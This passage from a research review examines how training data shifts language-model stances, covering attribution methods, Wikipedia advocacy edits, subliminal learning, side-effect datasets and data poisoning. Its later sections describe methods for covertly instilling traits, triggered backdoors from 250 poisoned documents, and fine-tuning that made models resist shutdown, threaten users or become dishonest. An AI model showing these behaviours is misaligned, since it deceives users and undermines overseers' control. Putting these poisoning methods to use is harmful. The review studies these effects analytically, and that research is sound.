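These behaviours depend on a recognisable kind of prompt that few other examples teach the model to answer, so removing or balancing a few hundred examples can change most of the relevant data. A liberal lean, however, appears across many subjects, and OLMo 3 acquired it even from coding problems. TURF would probably find little in those problems, because it can only match features that a language model can describe in the text.

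### A left-leaning corpus and a failed filter

The failure of filtering seems to conflict with evidence that political stances follow the training data. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, had language models classify documents from the training data of OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They also measured which side the politically engaged documents took on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare:

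data stance = (supporting − opposing) ÷ (supporting + opposing)

To measure the models' stances on the same issues, they used 239 statements from European voting advice websites. They gave each model 72 versions of each statement and sampled 30 answers to each version. The table shows the results for OLMo 3, along with the correlation between the stances in the data and those of the model trained on it.

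| OLMo 3 training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Mid-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

The average correlation across all models and datasets was 0.88. Each correlation was computed from only eight points, one per policy issue, so the uncertainty is considerable. For the mid-training data, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.59 to 0.98.

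The correlations also cannot show which dataset gave the model its stances, because the four pretraining and mid-training datasets lean the same way, with an average correlation of 0.96 between their stances. If a model's stances correlate at 0.91 with one dataset and that dataset correlates at 0.96 with a second, the model must correlate at about 0.76 or more with the second, even if it never trained on that second dataset. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as an association and say it does not show that altering the data would change the model.

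One possible reason the filter failed despite the strong correlation is that Rosser and Lee filtered only the last stage of training. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3's base model already leaned in the same direction as its later versions, though less consistently. Their sample of the pretraining data alone contains about 28,000 politically engaged documents, more than all the examples in Rosser and Lee's fine-tuning set. Deleting fine-tuning examples does not remove what the model learned from such documents.

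Left-leaning examples can also still outnumber right-leaning ones after heavy filtering. Ceron and colleagues analysed the SFT data for OLMo 3's instruction-following version. If the reasoning version's data has similar proportions, 25,000 examples would include about 570 left-leaning and 90 right-leaning ones. If a filter removed half of the left-leaning examples, the remaining 285 would still outnumber the right-leaning ones by more than three to one, a more lopsided ratio than in pretraining. Equalising the numbers would mean removing 84% of the original 570, and the coding experiment suggests that even this might not remove the model's lean.

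Experiments that add documents show more directly that pretraining text can change a stance. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on three kinds of Chinese-language text: news scripted by the Chinese government, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and random web documents. All three made the model's answers in Chinese more favourable to China's government, but the scripted news had the strongest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original model did nearly 80% of the time.

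Llama 2 had been trained on relatively little Chinese text, so each article may have had a larger effect than it would in a model with more Chinese training data. The comparison with unscripted news on the same events shows that the effect did not come only from the topic or the language. Waight and colleagues also gave every model ordinary post-training in English before testing it, so the favourable stance survived later training on other data. The documents responsible for OLMo 3's China-friendly answers, like those responsible for its liberal lean, may therefore be in a part of the training data that an SFT filter does not cover.

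## Animal welfare: Wikipedia edits and the wording of moral claims

Volunteers can also add text to training data to promote a cause. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and developers of language models routinely train on it, often including each article several times. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) used attribution to study 125 edits that a group called Pro-Animal Wikipedians made to 115 articles, adding sourced passages about animal welfare. The edited articles include those on McDonald's, the politician Dianne Feinstein and the African Development Bank, according to *Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia*, a summary of the study.

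Three tests by Brazilek and colleagues show that such edits help a language model predict text about animal welfare. This is narrower than their conclusion that the edits shape the values of language models.

### Ranking sections with TrackStar

The first test used TrackStar, the method that Chang and colleagues developed to trace facts. It is a refined form of gradient similarity. For each text m, it computes

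G(m) = R^(−1/2) P (∇ℓ(m) / √V)

and the score of a training text for a query is the cosine between their two vectors. V holds the typical squared size of each parameter's gradient, so dividing by √V keeps a few parameters with large gradients from dominating. P is a random projection that shrinks billions of entries to 65,536, few enough to store for every text. R describes how the shrunken gradients vary together. Because both vectors contain R^(−1/2), their product contains R⁻¹ where the influence formula has H⁻¹. Chang and colleagues compute R partly from the queries' own gradients, which plays down whatever all the queries share, such as a common phrasing.

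Taking the cosine greatly improves the rankings, because long, irrelevant texts otherwise tend to come first. When Chang and colleagues searched about 20 million Wikipedia sentences for those stating a given fact, plain gradient products scored 0.064, where 1 means that a correct sentence always ranks first. Using the cosine raised the score to 0.266, and the full method, TrackStar, reached 0.365. However, TrackStar only roughly predicts the effects of retraining. When Quirke and colleagues compared methods on GPT-2, it scored 0.184, lower even than EK-FAC.

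Brazilek and colleagues took 36 animal-welfare sections from 31 of the edited articles and paired each with another section of the same article, such as a company's history. They used Llama 3.1 8B to rank all 72 sections for 80 queries about animal welfare and 90 general queries about the same companies and people. If the rankings were random, half of the top sections would be about animal welfare on average.

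| Share of animal-welfare sections | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal-welfare queries | 68.0% | 66.6% | 63.7% |
| General queries | 51.7% | 49.4% | 48.3% |

The first row is clearly above chance, and the second is not. But many of the queries contain the words "animal welfare", so a keyword search would probably have produced a similar preference.

The general queries are also a weaker control than they seem. Brazilek and colleagues argue that a share near 50% rules out that the animal-welfare sections score well merely because they are longer or better written. That inference assumes both kinds of section are equally relevant to the general queries. But those queries cover topics like the number of stores, and the paired sections cover topics like store locations, so the share should have been well below 50%. Either TrackStar matched topics poorly here, or the animal-welfare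 sections had some general advantage that offset their lower relevance.

TrackStar can also score text the model has never seen, so a high score for a section suggests how training on that section would affect the model, but does not show that the edits had already changed Llama.

### Differentiating through a training run

The second test used MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) developed to avoid the approximations in other influence functions. It treats training as one long calculation and differentiates through all of it, so it doesn't need the inverse of H or the assumption that training has reached the lowest loss.

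Give each training example i a weight wᵢ, which is 1 if the example counts normally and 0 if the researcher removes it. Each update turns the current state of training, s, into the next one:

s(t + 1) = h(s(t), Σ wᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(s(t)))

The sum covers the examples in that update's minibatch, and h is the optimiser's rule for changing the parameters. The behaviour φ depends on the final state and therefore on every weight. MAGIC works backwards through the updates to compute the derivative of φ with respect to each weight. At each step, it records how much the examples in that minibatch affected φ, then computes how sensitive φ was to the state before the step.

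For example, suppose a model has one parameter, θ, which starts at 0. It trains with a learning rate of 0.5, taking one step on example A, with loss ½(θ − 1)², and then one on example B, with loss ½(θ − 3)². The first step moves θ to 0.5 and the second moves it to 1.75. Let φ be the final value of θ. B's influence on φ is 1.25, the size of its step. A's step was 0.5, but its influence on φ is only 0.25 because the step on B halves θ before adding 1.5.

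| Examples removed | Predicted final θ | Actual final θ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| A | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.25 | 0 |

The predictions are exact for one removal and slightly wrong for two, because MAGIC adds up separate effects and ignores how they interact. Ilyas and Engstrom found the same pattern in real models. When they removed a random 1% of the fine-tuning data for Gemma 2B, predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.97, but the predictions became less accurate as they removed more.

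According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), a single backward pass gives predictions for every subset of the training data. But each pass takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and each new behaviour requires another pass. The predictions also apply only to one training run, with its particular starting values and order of examples. The method works only if training responds smoothly to small changes in the weights, and in many standard setups it does not.

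### Ten out of ten in every run

Brazilek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 236 passages, 118 from the edits and 118 chosen at random from Wikipedia. For each set of queries, they trained with five random seeds and used MAGIC to rank the passages by how much removing each one would raise the loss on those queries.

In all five seeds, the ten most influential passages for the animal-welfare queries came from the edits. For the general queries, four to six of the top ten did. A random ranking would fill the top ten with edits about once in 1,250 tries, so chance cannot explain this result in all five seeds.

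The use of random passages for comparison can explain much of this result, though, because any text about farm animals or supermarkets' egg policies would probably help a model with these queries more than an arbitrary piece of Wikipedia would. Brazilek and colleagues chose unrelated passages on purpose, because earlier versions of the same articles would have shared names and topics with the edits and weakened the contrast. But comparing an article before and after the edit would isolate the edit's contribution. They also suggest a comparison with animal-welfare text by other writers, which would show whether the volunteers' framing matters.

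To validate the scores, they left out five subsets of the passages in each run and compared MAGIC's predictions with the results. The rank correlation was 1.00 in all ten runs, with a reported p-value below 10⁻²³. Five results are too few to produce a p-value that small. Lane explains in *Rank Randomization for Association (Spearman's ρ)* that an exact test counts the possible orders. Five items have 120 possible orders, and only one matches the prediction, so the one-sided p-value is 1/120, or about 0.008.

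The reported figure probably comes from a standard formula that, according to SciPy's *Spearman correlation coefficient*, is accurate only for many observations. The formula divides by 1 − ρ, which is zero for a perfect correlation, and rounding error then produces a p-value of about 10⁻²⁴. The validation is still fairly good evidence, because ten perfect orderings are much less likely than one to occur by chance. But the runs share the same documents, and Quirke and colleagues used 400 retrained models to check MAGIC. The validation also covers only the loss on the queries.

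### What the drop in perplexity means

In the third test, Brazilek and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the small Llama on the edits and another on the random passages. They measured each copy's perplexity, the exponential of its average loss per token. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

| Model | Perplexity on the edits | Perplexity on the random passages |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.9 | 15.5 |
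| Fine-tuned on the edits | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Fine-tuned on the random passages | 12.4 | 11.4 |

The main result is that perplexity on animal-welfare text was 32% lower after training on the edits than after training on the random passages. It was 29% lower than the original model's. The abstract describes the test text as held-out, but according to the description of the method, the models predicted the same two sets of passages they were trained on. Some of the improvement may therefore be memorisation.

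Training on the random passages lowered perplexity on those passages nearly as much, by 26%. This does not show that the random passages changed the model's values, because fine-tuning on almost any text makes similar text easier to predict. For example, a model can become better at predicting criticism of a company without becoming more critical of it.

Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they measured prediction, not what a chatbot says in conversation. A more direct test was available, since Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) had already scored models on their reasoning about animals in a study of deliberate training on values. The authors also have an interest in the outcome, as Gnauck belongs to the group that made the edits and Brazilek works at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, which does research on AI and animal welfare. They disclose this affiliation but share the edits and queries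 only on request, which makes the results harder to check.

### Dates and commitments at the top

Among the edits, those with concrete, dated details ranked highest. A passage on a restaurant group's promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and an animal-welfare organisation's criticism of the group's slow progress, was in MAGIC's top ten in four of the five seeds. Four others made the top ten in three seeds, including ones on a supermarket's commitment to sell only cage-free eggs by 2027 and a politician's record on a ballot measure about confining farm animals. Scorecard ratings and brief statements of a politician's position did not consistently rank near the top.

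This pattern could mean that surprising text has more influence. A model can guess that a politician says she opposes cruelty, but not which year a supermarket chose for its pledge. But nobody measured the loss on each edit, and there are simpler explanations. One is that brief statements contain fewer words to learn from. Another is that the example queries are short questions or search phrases without answers, such as "Supermarket E cage free eggs", so a passage about cage-free eggs can score well just by making those words more likely. Brazilek and colleagues noticed the pattern by reading the ranking and did not vary the amount of detail.

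### From a small fine-tuning run to a large model

Brazilek and colleagues argue that the edits have already influenced the largest commercial models. They assume that such a model trains on 15 trillion tokens, compared with 1 trillion for the small Llama, and that developers give Wikipedia three times the normal weight and repeat it three times. Under these assumptions, the effect would be diluted by a factor of only 15/9, or about 1.7. After allowing for other factors, they estimate a dilution of two to five times.

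The calculation wrongly starts from an effect measured in fine-tuning, where the edits were half of all the passages, rather than in pretraining on a trillion tokens. If each of the 118 passages had 500 tokens and counted nine times, they would make up about one token in 28 million of the larger model's data. Brazilek and colleagues also argue that news articles and press releases reinforce the edits by repeating the same information. That repetition makes it more likely that models have learned about a broken pledge, but it also makes Wikipedia less likely to be the reason.

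### Changing one feature of the wording

Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, tested the effect of wording by experiment instead of inferring it from a ranking. They built 1,000 pairs of short passages about animals, 100 for each of ten language features. The passages in each pair describe the same scene but differ in one feature. In a pair that tests moral vocabulary, for instance, one passage says there is a "moral duty" to free animals trapped in a ventilation shaft, and the other says there is a "protocol".

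They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B separately on the 100 passages with each feature and the 100 without it, using five seeds, which made 200 models in total. To measure stance, they wrote 50 questions with two answers each. One answer sides with the animals, and the other acknowledges the harm but reaches a different conclusion. The two share nearly all their vocabulary about animal welfare, so knowing the words should not favour either. The score is

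average log-probability per token of the pro-animal answer − the same for the other answer

Before fine-tuning, both models already favored the pro-animal answer to 48 of the 50 questions. Llama's score was 0.774, which means it gave the tokens of the pro-animal answer about 2.2 times the probability of those of the other answer, on a geometric average. The table shows how much higher the score was after training on passages with a feature than after training on passages without it.

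| Feature of the training passages | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certain claims instead of tentative ones | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 (not significant) |
| Evaluative adjectives | +0.164 | +0.039 (not significant) |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Present instead of distant past | +0.069 | +0.069 |
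| First person | +0.003 (not significant) | not significant |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a model learns a position from text that asserts it, but learns only about the scene when the text just describes one. Most of the effects have the same direction in both models, which is encouraging. But the significance tests cover only randomness in training. Every seed used the same passages and the same 50 questions, so the tests cannot show whether new passages would give the same results. They might not, because hedging and uncertainty are nearly the same feature, yet in Mistral one had a clear effect and the other almost none.

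Most of the fine-tuned Llama models also ended up less favourable to animals than the original. Training on claims stated with certainty lowered the score to 0.688, and training on tentative claims lowered it to 0.496. The gap between these two scores is the largest effect in the table, even though both scores fell. Among passages that had the feature being tested, only those with moral vocabulary, evaluative adjectives or severe harm raised Llama's score above its starting point.

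### Stance or style

The models may have learned an emphatic style instead of a position. A summary of *Assert, don't describe* includes three of the test questions. In the one on octopus farming, the pro-animal answer calls octopuses "highly sentient" and the harm "severe", while the other answer omits both intensifiers and concludes that farming is "ethically defensible enough". A model just trained on forceful text could prefer the first answer for its tone alone. Brazilek and Dunn concede that the pro-animal answers are somewhat more declarative, but think the effects are too robust for that to be the main cause.

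Some of the training passages make the stylistic explanation more plausible. The example for evaluative adjectives praises a worker's "impressive quick action", and the example for certainty reports that sensors have "conclusively confirmed" an animal's presence. Neither contains a claim about how people should treat animals, but both kinds of passage raised Llama's preference for the pro-animal answers. Rewriting the test answers so that the anti-animal answer is the forceful one would distinguish between the two explanations.

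The test also doesn't measure what answers the models would write on their own. Brazilek and Dunn adapted their questions from the benchmark described in Inspect Evals' *ANIMA*. The benchmark grades a model's moral reasoning on 13 dimensions, including whether the model acknowledges uncertainty. A model that learned to prefer unhedged claims could score lower on that dimension even as its preference for pro-animal answers grew.

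### Why the two studies favour different texts

The studies use "concrete" in two senses, which is partly why they seem to disagree more than they do. In the Wikipedia edits it means names, dates and commitments, while in the paired passages it means sensory detail, such as the feel of cold steel. No one has tested whether adding a date to a moral claim makes it more or less effective.

The larger difference is in what they measured. A passage about a 2027 egg pledge helps a model predict questions about eggs, whatever the model's stance, while a passage that calls cages cruel may teach it little about any company but still make it favour answers that condemn cages.

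Brazilek and Dunn found direct evidence that the two measures can give different results. When they first measured perplexity on animal-welfare queries, moral vocabulary and hedging appeared to have strong effects. The effects almost disappeared when they rewrote the pairs so that both passages contained nearly the same animal-welfare words. The models had learned the vocabulary, which is a good reason not to interpret the 32% difference in perplexity as a change in values.

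Brazilek and Dunn had also tried MAGIC on the paired passages. As they increased the number of pairs from 100 to 1,000, the estimated effects shrank towards zero, and the largest ones changed sign between versions of the dataset. They explain that two passages that differ in one feature have almost the same gradient, so noise from the training order obscures the difference. MAGIC had worked on the Wikipedia edits because their subject was different from that of the random passages. The method may therefore be least reliable for comparing texts that treat the same subject differently, which is the comparison most useful for studying stances.

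If moral wording moves a model's stance, Wikipedia is a poor place to use it. A reader of the summary objected that the encyclopedia should describe its subjects neutrally, and a reply agreed. The volunteers can record a broken promise about cages, but they can't call the cages cruel. Brazilek and colleagues could test whether neutral wording is enough to move a model's stance by giving the 50 paired questions to the model they fine-tuned on the edits.

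## Ordinary-looking data that shifts a stance it never mentions

Every text in the animal-welfare studies mentioned animals, so a developer worried about that stance could have found them with a keyword search. Training data can also change a model's behaviour on subjects that appear nowhere in it. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, describe 6,575 small datasets designed to have such effects. Researchers previously knew of only a few dozen, which they had built by hand or found by accident.

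The team, from the research organisation Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, chose eight target behaviours. Two are stances: preferring academic careers to industry, and siding with a more advanced civilisation against humanity. In the other six, the model resists being shut down, threatens the user, encourages self-harm, encourages drunk driving, loses its composure when users are hostile, or answers as if it lived in the nineteenth century.

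### Three criteria and how to score them

A typical dataset has 150 prompts with answers. Ye and colleagues wanted each dataset to elicit its target behaviour, read like ordinary training data, and have an effect a reader would not expect.

To measure elicitation, they fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-1.7B on the dataset and asked it 75 to 96 questions, most of which do not mention the behaviour. A judge model gave each answer a score of 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1. To pass, a dataset needed an average score above the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the model before fine-tuning, and at least three answers that showed the behaviour. This threshold is low enough that one dataset passed with only three threatening answers out of 96.

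To measure naturalness, Ye and colleagues had a judge model compare pairs of datasets and choose the one that looked more like real training data. Single verdicts were unreliable. Among pairs where the judge gave a clear preference in both orders, swapping the order changed that preference 42% of the time. The researchers therefore combined 16 comparisons per dataset into a rating with a Bradley-Terry model. Many datasets received naturalness ratings as high as that of a sample of Tülu 3's SFT data.

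Ye and colleagues measured surprise by how badly other language models predicted the effect. In the open-ended version, a model read the dataset and listed up to four likely side effects, and a judge compared the list with the actual effect. In the multiple-choice version, three models each picked one of the eight behaviours. All three picked wrongly for about 1,300 of the 6,575 datasets (20%). The rest are less surprising, because the researchers set no minimum score for naturalness or surprise in the final selection.

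One of the datasets that all three models misjudged consists largely of cooking advice, such as how to turn tofu and peanut butter into a stir fry. After training on it, the model told a user who had drunk two glasses of wine, "You can definitely drive home". Its average score for encouraging drunk driving rose from 0.102 to 0.224. Some of the cooking answers are very reassuring ("No problem at all!"), and the model may have learned to reassure people in general, but nobody has tested this.

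### A search that used influence as a reward

Ye and colleagues produced 9,119 candidates with four methods. In one, language models repeatedly made small changes to descriptions of datasets and kept the descriptions whose datasets scored best. In another, reinforcement learning trained a generator to rewrite ordinary answers. The other two methods came from research on subliminal learning. A cheaper judge model guided the search, and stronger models not used in the search then rescored the results.

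The generator was rewarded for each example according to an influence score. The score estimated how much giving that example more weight in a single training step would raise the probability of answers that show the target behaviour, compared with neutral answers. The generator's scores kept improving throughout its 100 training steps. But for seven of the eight behaviours, the most effective datasets were made from examples it produced after 20 to 50 steps, and later datasets were less effective. For the preference for academia, average elicitation fell from a peak of 0.163 to 0.077 at the end of training.

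Examples that strongly influenced one training step therefore did not always make an effective dataset for a full fine-tuning run. Part of the gap could instead arise because the influence scores were measured on answers written in advance, while the elicitation scores were measured on answers the model wrote itself. Each elicitation figure also averages only three datasets, so the peak is probably somewhat exaggerated.

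### Can a reader predict the effect?

Ye and colleagues asked 25 machine learning researchers to read datasets and choose which of the eight behaviours each one would cause. Four failed an attention check, and the other 21 made 168 predictions about 64 datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, did the same task.

| What counts as correct | Random guessing | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
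| Any behaviour that the dataset causes | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the target behaviour | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

Guessing does so well in the first row because most datasets cause several behaviours. Of the 64 datasets, 43 made the trained model resist shutdown, so giving that answer every time would have scored at least 67%, more than the researchers scored. GPT-5.6 Sol gave that answer often, and most of its additional credit in the first row came from it. The second row is better evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol can predict side effects and that researchers mostly can't.

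The researchers also tended to struggle with the same datasets as the language models. They scored 24 percentage points above chance on datasets that all three multiple-choice models identified, and 5 points above on datasets that none did.

### Effects in other models

To test whether the effects depended on Qwen3-1.7B, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five other models on every dataset: two from the Llama family and three larger ones from the Qwen family. The target behaviour increased in all five models for 72% of the datasets. That share was 85% for the nineteenth-century persona and 55% for drunk driving. It was 84% for datasets whose effect the multiple-choice models had predicted, and 53% for those that all three had got wrong.

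These results concern whole datasets, so they are compatible with the finding by Paulo and colleagues that models disagree about individual examples.

The 72% is probably too high, because Ye and colleagues later found that ordinary training data alone can raise some of the behaviours above the threshold, and the test of other models did not correct for this. For a second release, with 18 behaviours, they required each dataset to score well above 40 models trained on random samples from Tülu 3. When they retrained Qwen3-1.7B on 540 of those datasets, 66% met the stricter standard again.

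Of the datasets that caused the behaviour they were designed to cause, 96% also caused at least one they were not designed to cause, and 71% made the model resist shutdown. Ye and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning makes the model more likely to engage with questions about shutdown, which it previously answered with disclaimers or standard refusals. Rosser and Lee had a similar problem when measuring political lean, because part of the apparent shift came from the model starting to answer at all.

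### Surprising to the model or surprising to a reader

A text can be surprising because the model gives its words a low probability, or because a human reader does not expect its effect. The texts about vermilion by Sun and colleagues had a low probability under the model. The effect of the cooking advice surprises readers, although recipes are easy for a language model to predict. A well-behaved model would give a low probability to an answer full of racial hatred, but nobody would be surprised if training on such answers made it racist.

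Ye and colleagues' results show that text can have effects readers don't expect. They did not measure the probability the model assigned to the examples in their datasets, so their results don't show that improbable text has more influence.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that one model can pass a trait to another through data that has no apparent connection to the trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Syla and Li, 2026), a set of lecture notes from an MIT course, describes the best-known example. A teacher model receives a hidden instruction to love owls and then continues lists of random-looking numbers. A student model trained on the numbers alone becomes much more likely to name the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

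The instruction slightly changes the probability of each number the teacher writes. The change is almost undetectable in a single list but consistent across thousands. *Subliminal learning* happens because the student's parameters already link these small changes in number choice to the trait, so learning the number choices also brings out the trait. The teacher does not encrypt a message in the lists.

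In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), researchers added a fixed vector to a teacher model's activations, and the student always learned a similar vector from the teacher's number sequences. Whether the student also displayed the trait depended on how well the vector produced that trait when added directly to the model.

Cloud and colleagues found the original effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a Qwen model, when teacher and student started from the same model. It generally fails between unrelated models, probably because their parameters link number choices to traits in different ways. Later work partly overcame this limit by using ordinary-looking text instead of numbers. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports passing positive sentiment about Catholicism, Stalin and Ronald Reagan between model families, which is closer to a change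 of stance than a preference for owls is.

The training method may matter too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to low-rank adapters. This explanation is hard to check for the GPT models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) reports that most demonstrations of subliminal learning need tens of thousands of examples. The study compared the vector the student learned with the teacher's known vector and found that an error too small to notice in a single gradient can dominate the result of a long training run. Correcting the gradient for curvature brought the student's vector much closer to the teacher's. This supports keeping the inverse-Hessian term (H⁻¹), which corrects for curvature, in influence functions when each example carries only a weak signal.

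### Many weak correlations

A teacher doesn't have to write the data. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, the research paper on which the MIT lecture drew, select examples from an existing preference dataset. They call the method logit-linear selection. Let s be an instruction that describes the target behaviour, such as "always respond in Spanish". For a prompt p with accepted answer r⁺ and rejected answer r⁻, the score is

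[log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

If the model's log-probability is 2.0 higher for the accepted answer than for the rejected one, and adding the instruction raises this gap to 2.3, the pair scores 0.3. The researchers discard pairs openly related to the behaviour, keep the highest-scoring of the rest, and train a student on them without the instruction.

They explain why this works with an approximation:

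log P(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

Here φ(s) is a vector for the instruction and ψ(p, r) is a vector for the prompt and answer, each with roughly 10,000 entries. If v is the difference between φ with the instruction and φ without it, the score of a pair is approximately

v · [ψ(p, r⁺) − ψ(p, r⁻)]

As in the value predictions for OLMo 3, the selected pairs' scores add up to the score of their summed vectors. Training on these pairs moves the model roughly in the direction of the summed vector. Most pairs have nothing to do with Spanish, but each has a small positive or negative correlation with v by chance. Selecting many pairs with a small positive correlation produces a sum that points clearly towards v.

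The students learned the target behaviours, including answering in Spanish after training on English text, preferring a particular animal, and adopting the persona of an evil ruler. The effects also carried over between model families, as the approximation predicts if different models have similar vectors ψ. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms this for sycophancy and misalignment. In every student model tested, training on the selected pairs increased the trait more than training on random pairs did.

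Ye and colleagues used a version of the method for SFT data, with less success. Only four of the eight datasets in their collection qualified. Aden-Ali and colleagues had warned that selection is less effective on SFT data because the examples are often less diverse and tend to push the model in some other shared direction.

### What a search for top examples misses

Suppose 1,000 training examples each raise a stance by 0.01 units and five others each raise it by 1 unit. The weak examples contribute 10 units in total and the strong ones contribute 5. An accurate ranking puts the five strong examples first, and retraining without them lowers the total shift from 15 units to 10. The test succeeds, but two thirds of the shift remains, and removing the next five examples would lower it by only 0.05 units.

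Errors in the scores make the problem worse. If we added 9,000 examples with no influence and gave every score an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the top 1,000 would include about 117 of the weak examples, compared with 100 in a random selection. Removing the top 1,000 would work hardly better than removing 1,000 at random, which is what Rosser and Lee found for OLMo 3's liberal lean.

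Random errors partly cancel when a researcher adds up scores. The total for the 1,000 weak examples would be 10, with a standard error of about 3. If these examples share a source or a topic, comparing the total influence of whole groups could find them even though ranking individual examples could not. Reading them one at a time would not help either. Syla and Li point out that an example selected in this way can look harmless while many together carry a strong signal.

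The datasets of Ye and colleagues give some evidence that influence can be this diffuse. For one of their methods, phantom transfer, they drew 256 random samples of 150 answers for each behaviour from pools of at least 19,000. About 80% of the samples qualified for the collection. If a few answers in each pool had been responsible, most samples would have missed them. The low bar for elicitation weakens this evidence, since ordinary data would also have passed it for some behaviours.

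### Sports teams and politics

Fine-tuning a model on an unrelated preference can change its political answers without moving them in any clear direction. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, one on 98 sports teams from coastal US states and the other on 99 from the American South. Each training example was a question about the model's favourite sports team, answered with a team's name. Terry expected the coastal copy to become more liberal and the Southern copy more conservative.

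Both copies then rated their agreement with nine political positions on a scale from 0 to 9. The original model had put more than 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine positions. The fine-tuned copies spread their probability more widely and sometimes gave very different answers. For example, both often rated their support for the US immigration enforcement agency ICE at 0, while the original model had chosen 5.

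But the two copies changed in much the same way, so the region of the teams made little difference to the political answers. Neither copy moved clearly to the left or right. Both became more supportive of gun rights, usually a conservative position, and also supported abortion, usually a liberal one.

Terry suggests that the fine-tuned models may have learned to express opinions in general, since the original model usually said it had none when asked to explain its ratings. The fine-tuned models may also have become less coherent, so some of the shift may be noise. When asked to explain a rating of 9 for abortion, the coastal model once replied, "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". Training a third copy on answers with no regional associations, such as favourite colours, would show whether sports contributed to the shift.

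### Business skills and dishonesty

The same kind of side effect has occurred in a commercial model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that training the previous version, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8.

The new model did not show the same misconduct in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. It was also worse at business, because it fell for more scams and negotiated less well. At the highest effort setting, it finished with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7.

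Anthropic does not say how it traced the dishonesty to this training or how large the effect was. The two models probably differ in other ways too, so comparing them is weaker evidence than retraining the same model with and without the business training. This effect may also be less surprising than the one from cooking advice, since bargaining can reward bluffing. Removing all the business training took away useful skills along with the dishonesty, and Anthropic is now working on training that improves business performance without making the model less honest.

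## Poisoned data: how little is needed and whether attribution finds it

Anthropic's business training made its model less honest by accident. In data poisoning, someone deliberately adds examples to the training data to change a model without its developer's consent. Some poisoners want a triggered response, where the model behaves normally until a certain phrase appears in the prompt. Others want to give the model a lasting opinion about a person, company or topic, which reaches every user who asks. Poisoned data can also change a model's general character, as the bad advice behind emergent misalignment does. The aim affects both how much data a poisoner needs and whether a defender can find it.

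### 250 documents and a trigger

The best-known figure for how many poisoned documents it takes to train a triggered response into a model is 250. It comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, in which Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 documents were enough for both, and 100 were too few. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016%.

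The models wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, which is a malfunction rather than a change of stance. Two other triggered behaviours also depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share: switching from English to German, and complying with harmful requests after fine-tuning. Further training on clean text weakened the language switch. Souly and colleagues did not test whether any of the pretraining effects survive normal post-training.

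The number of poisoned documents may matter more than their share of the training data because clean text doesn't contain the trigger. Adding more clean text teaches the model nothing about what should follow the trigger, so it doesn't counteract the poisoned documents. Clean text can counteract a planted opinion, however, because it may discuss the same person or company.

### How much text shifts an opinion

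A small fine-tuning dataset can be enough to shift a model's stance. In *Propaganda AI*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 100 negative answers about a public figure and 100 answers about other topics. The models then answered 73% to 88% of new questions about that person negatively. But the researchers compared these answers with answers on other topics, not with the models' answers about the person before fine-tuning. In a separate audit of existing models, they found that Llama 3.1 8B already described this person negatively, so fine-tuning probably caused only part of the difference.

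A comparison with clean training matters because any fine-tuning can change a model's measured opinions. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning changed models' scores on a political questionnaire, but that the political content of the data made no difference to the scores.

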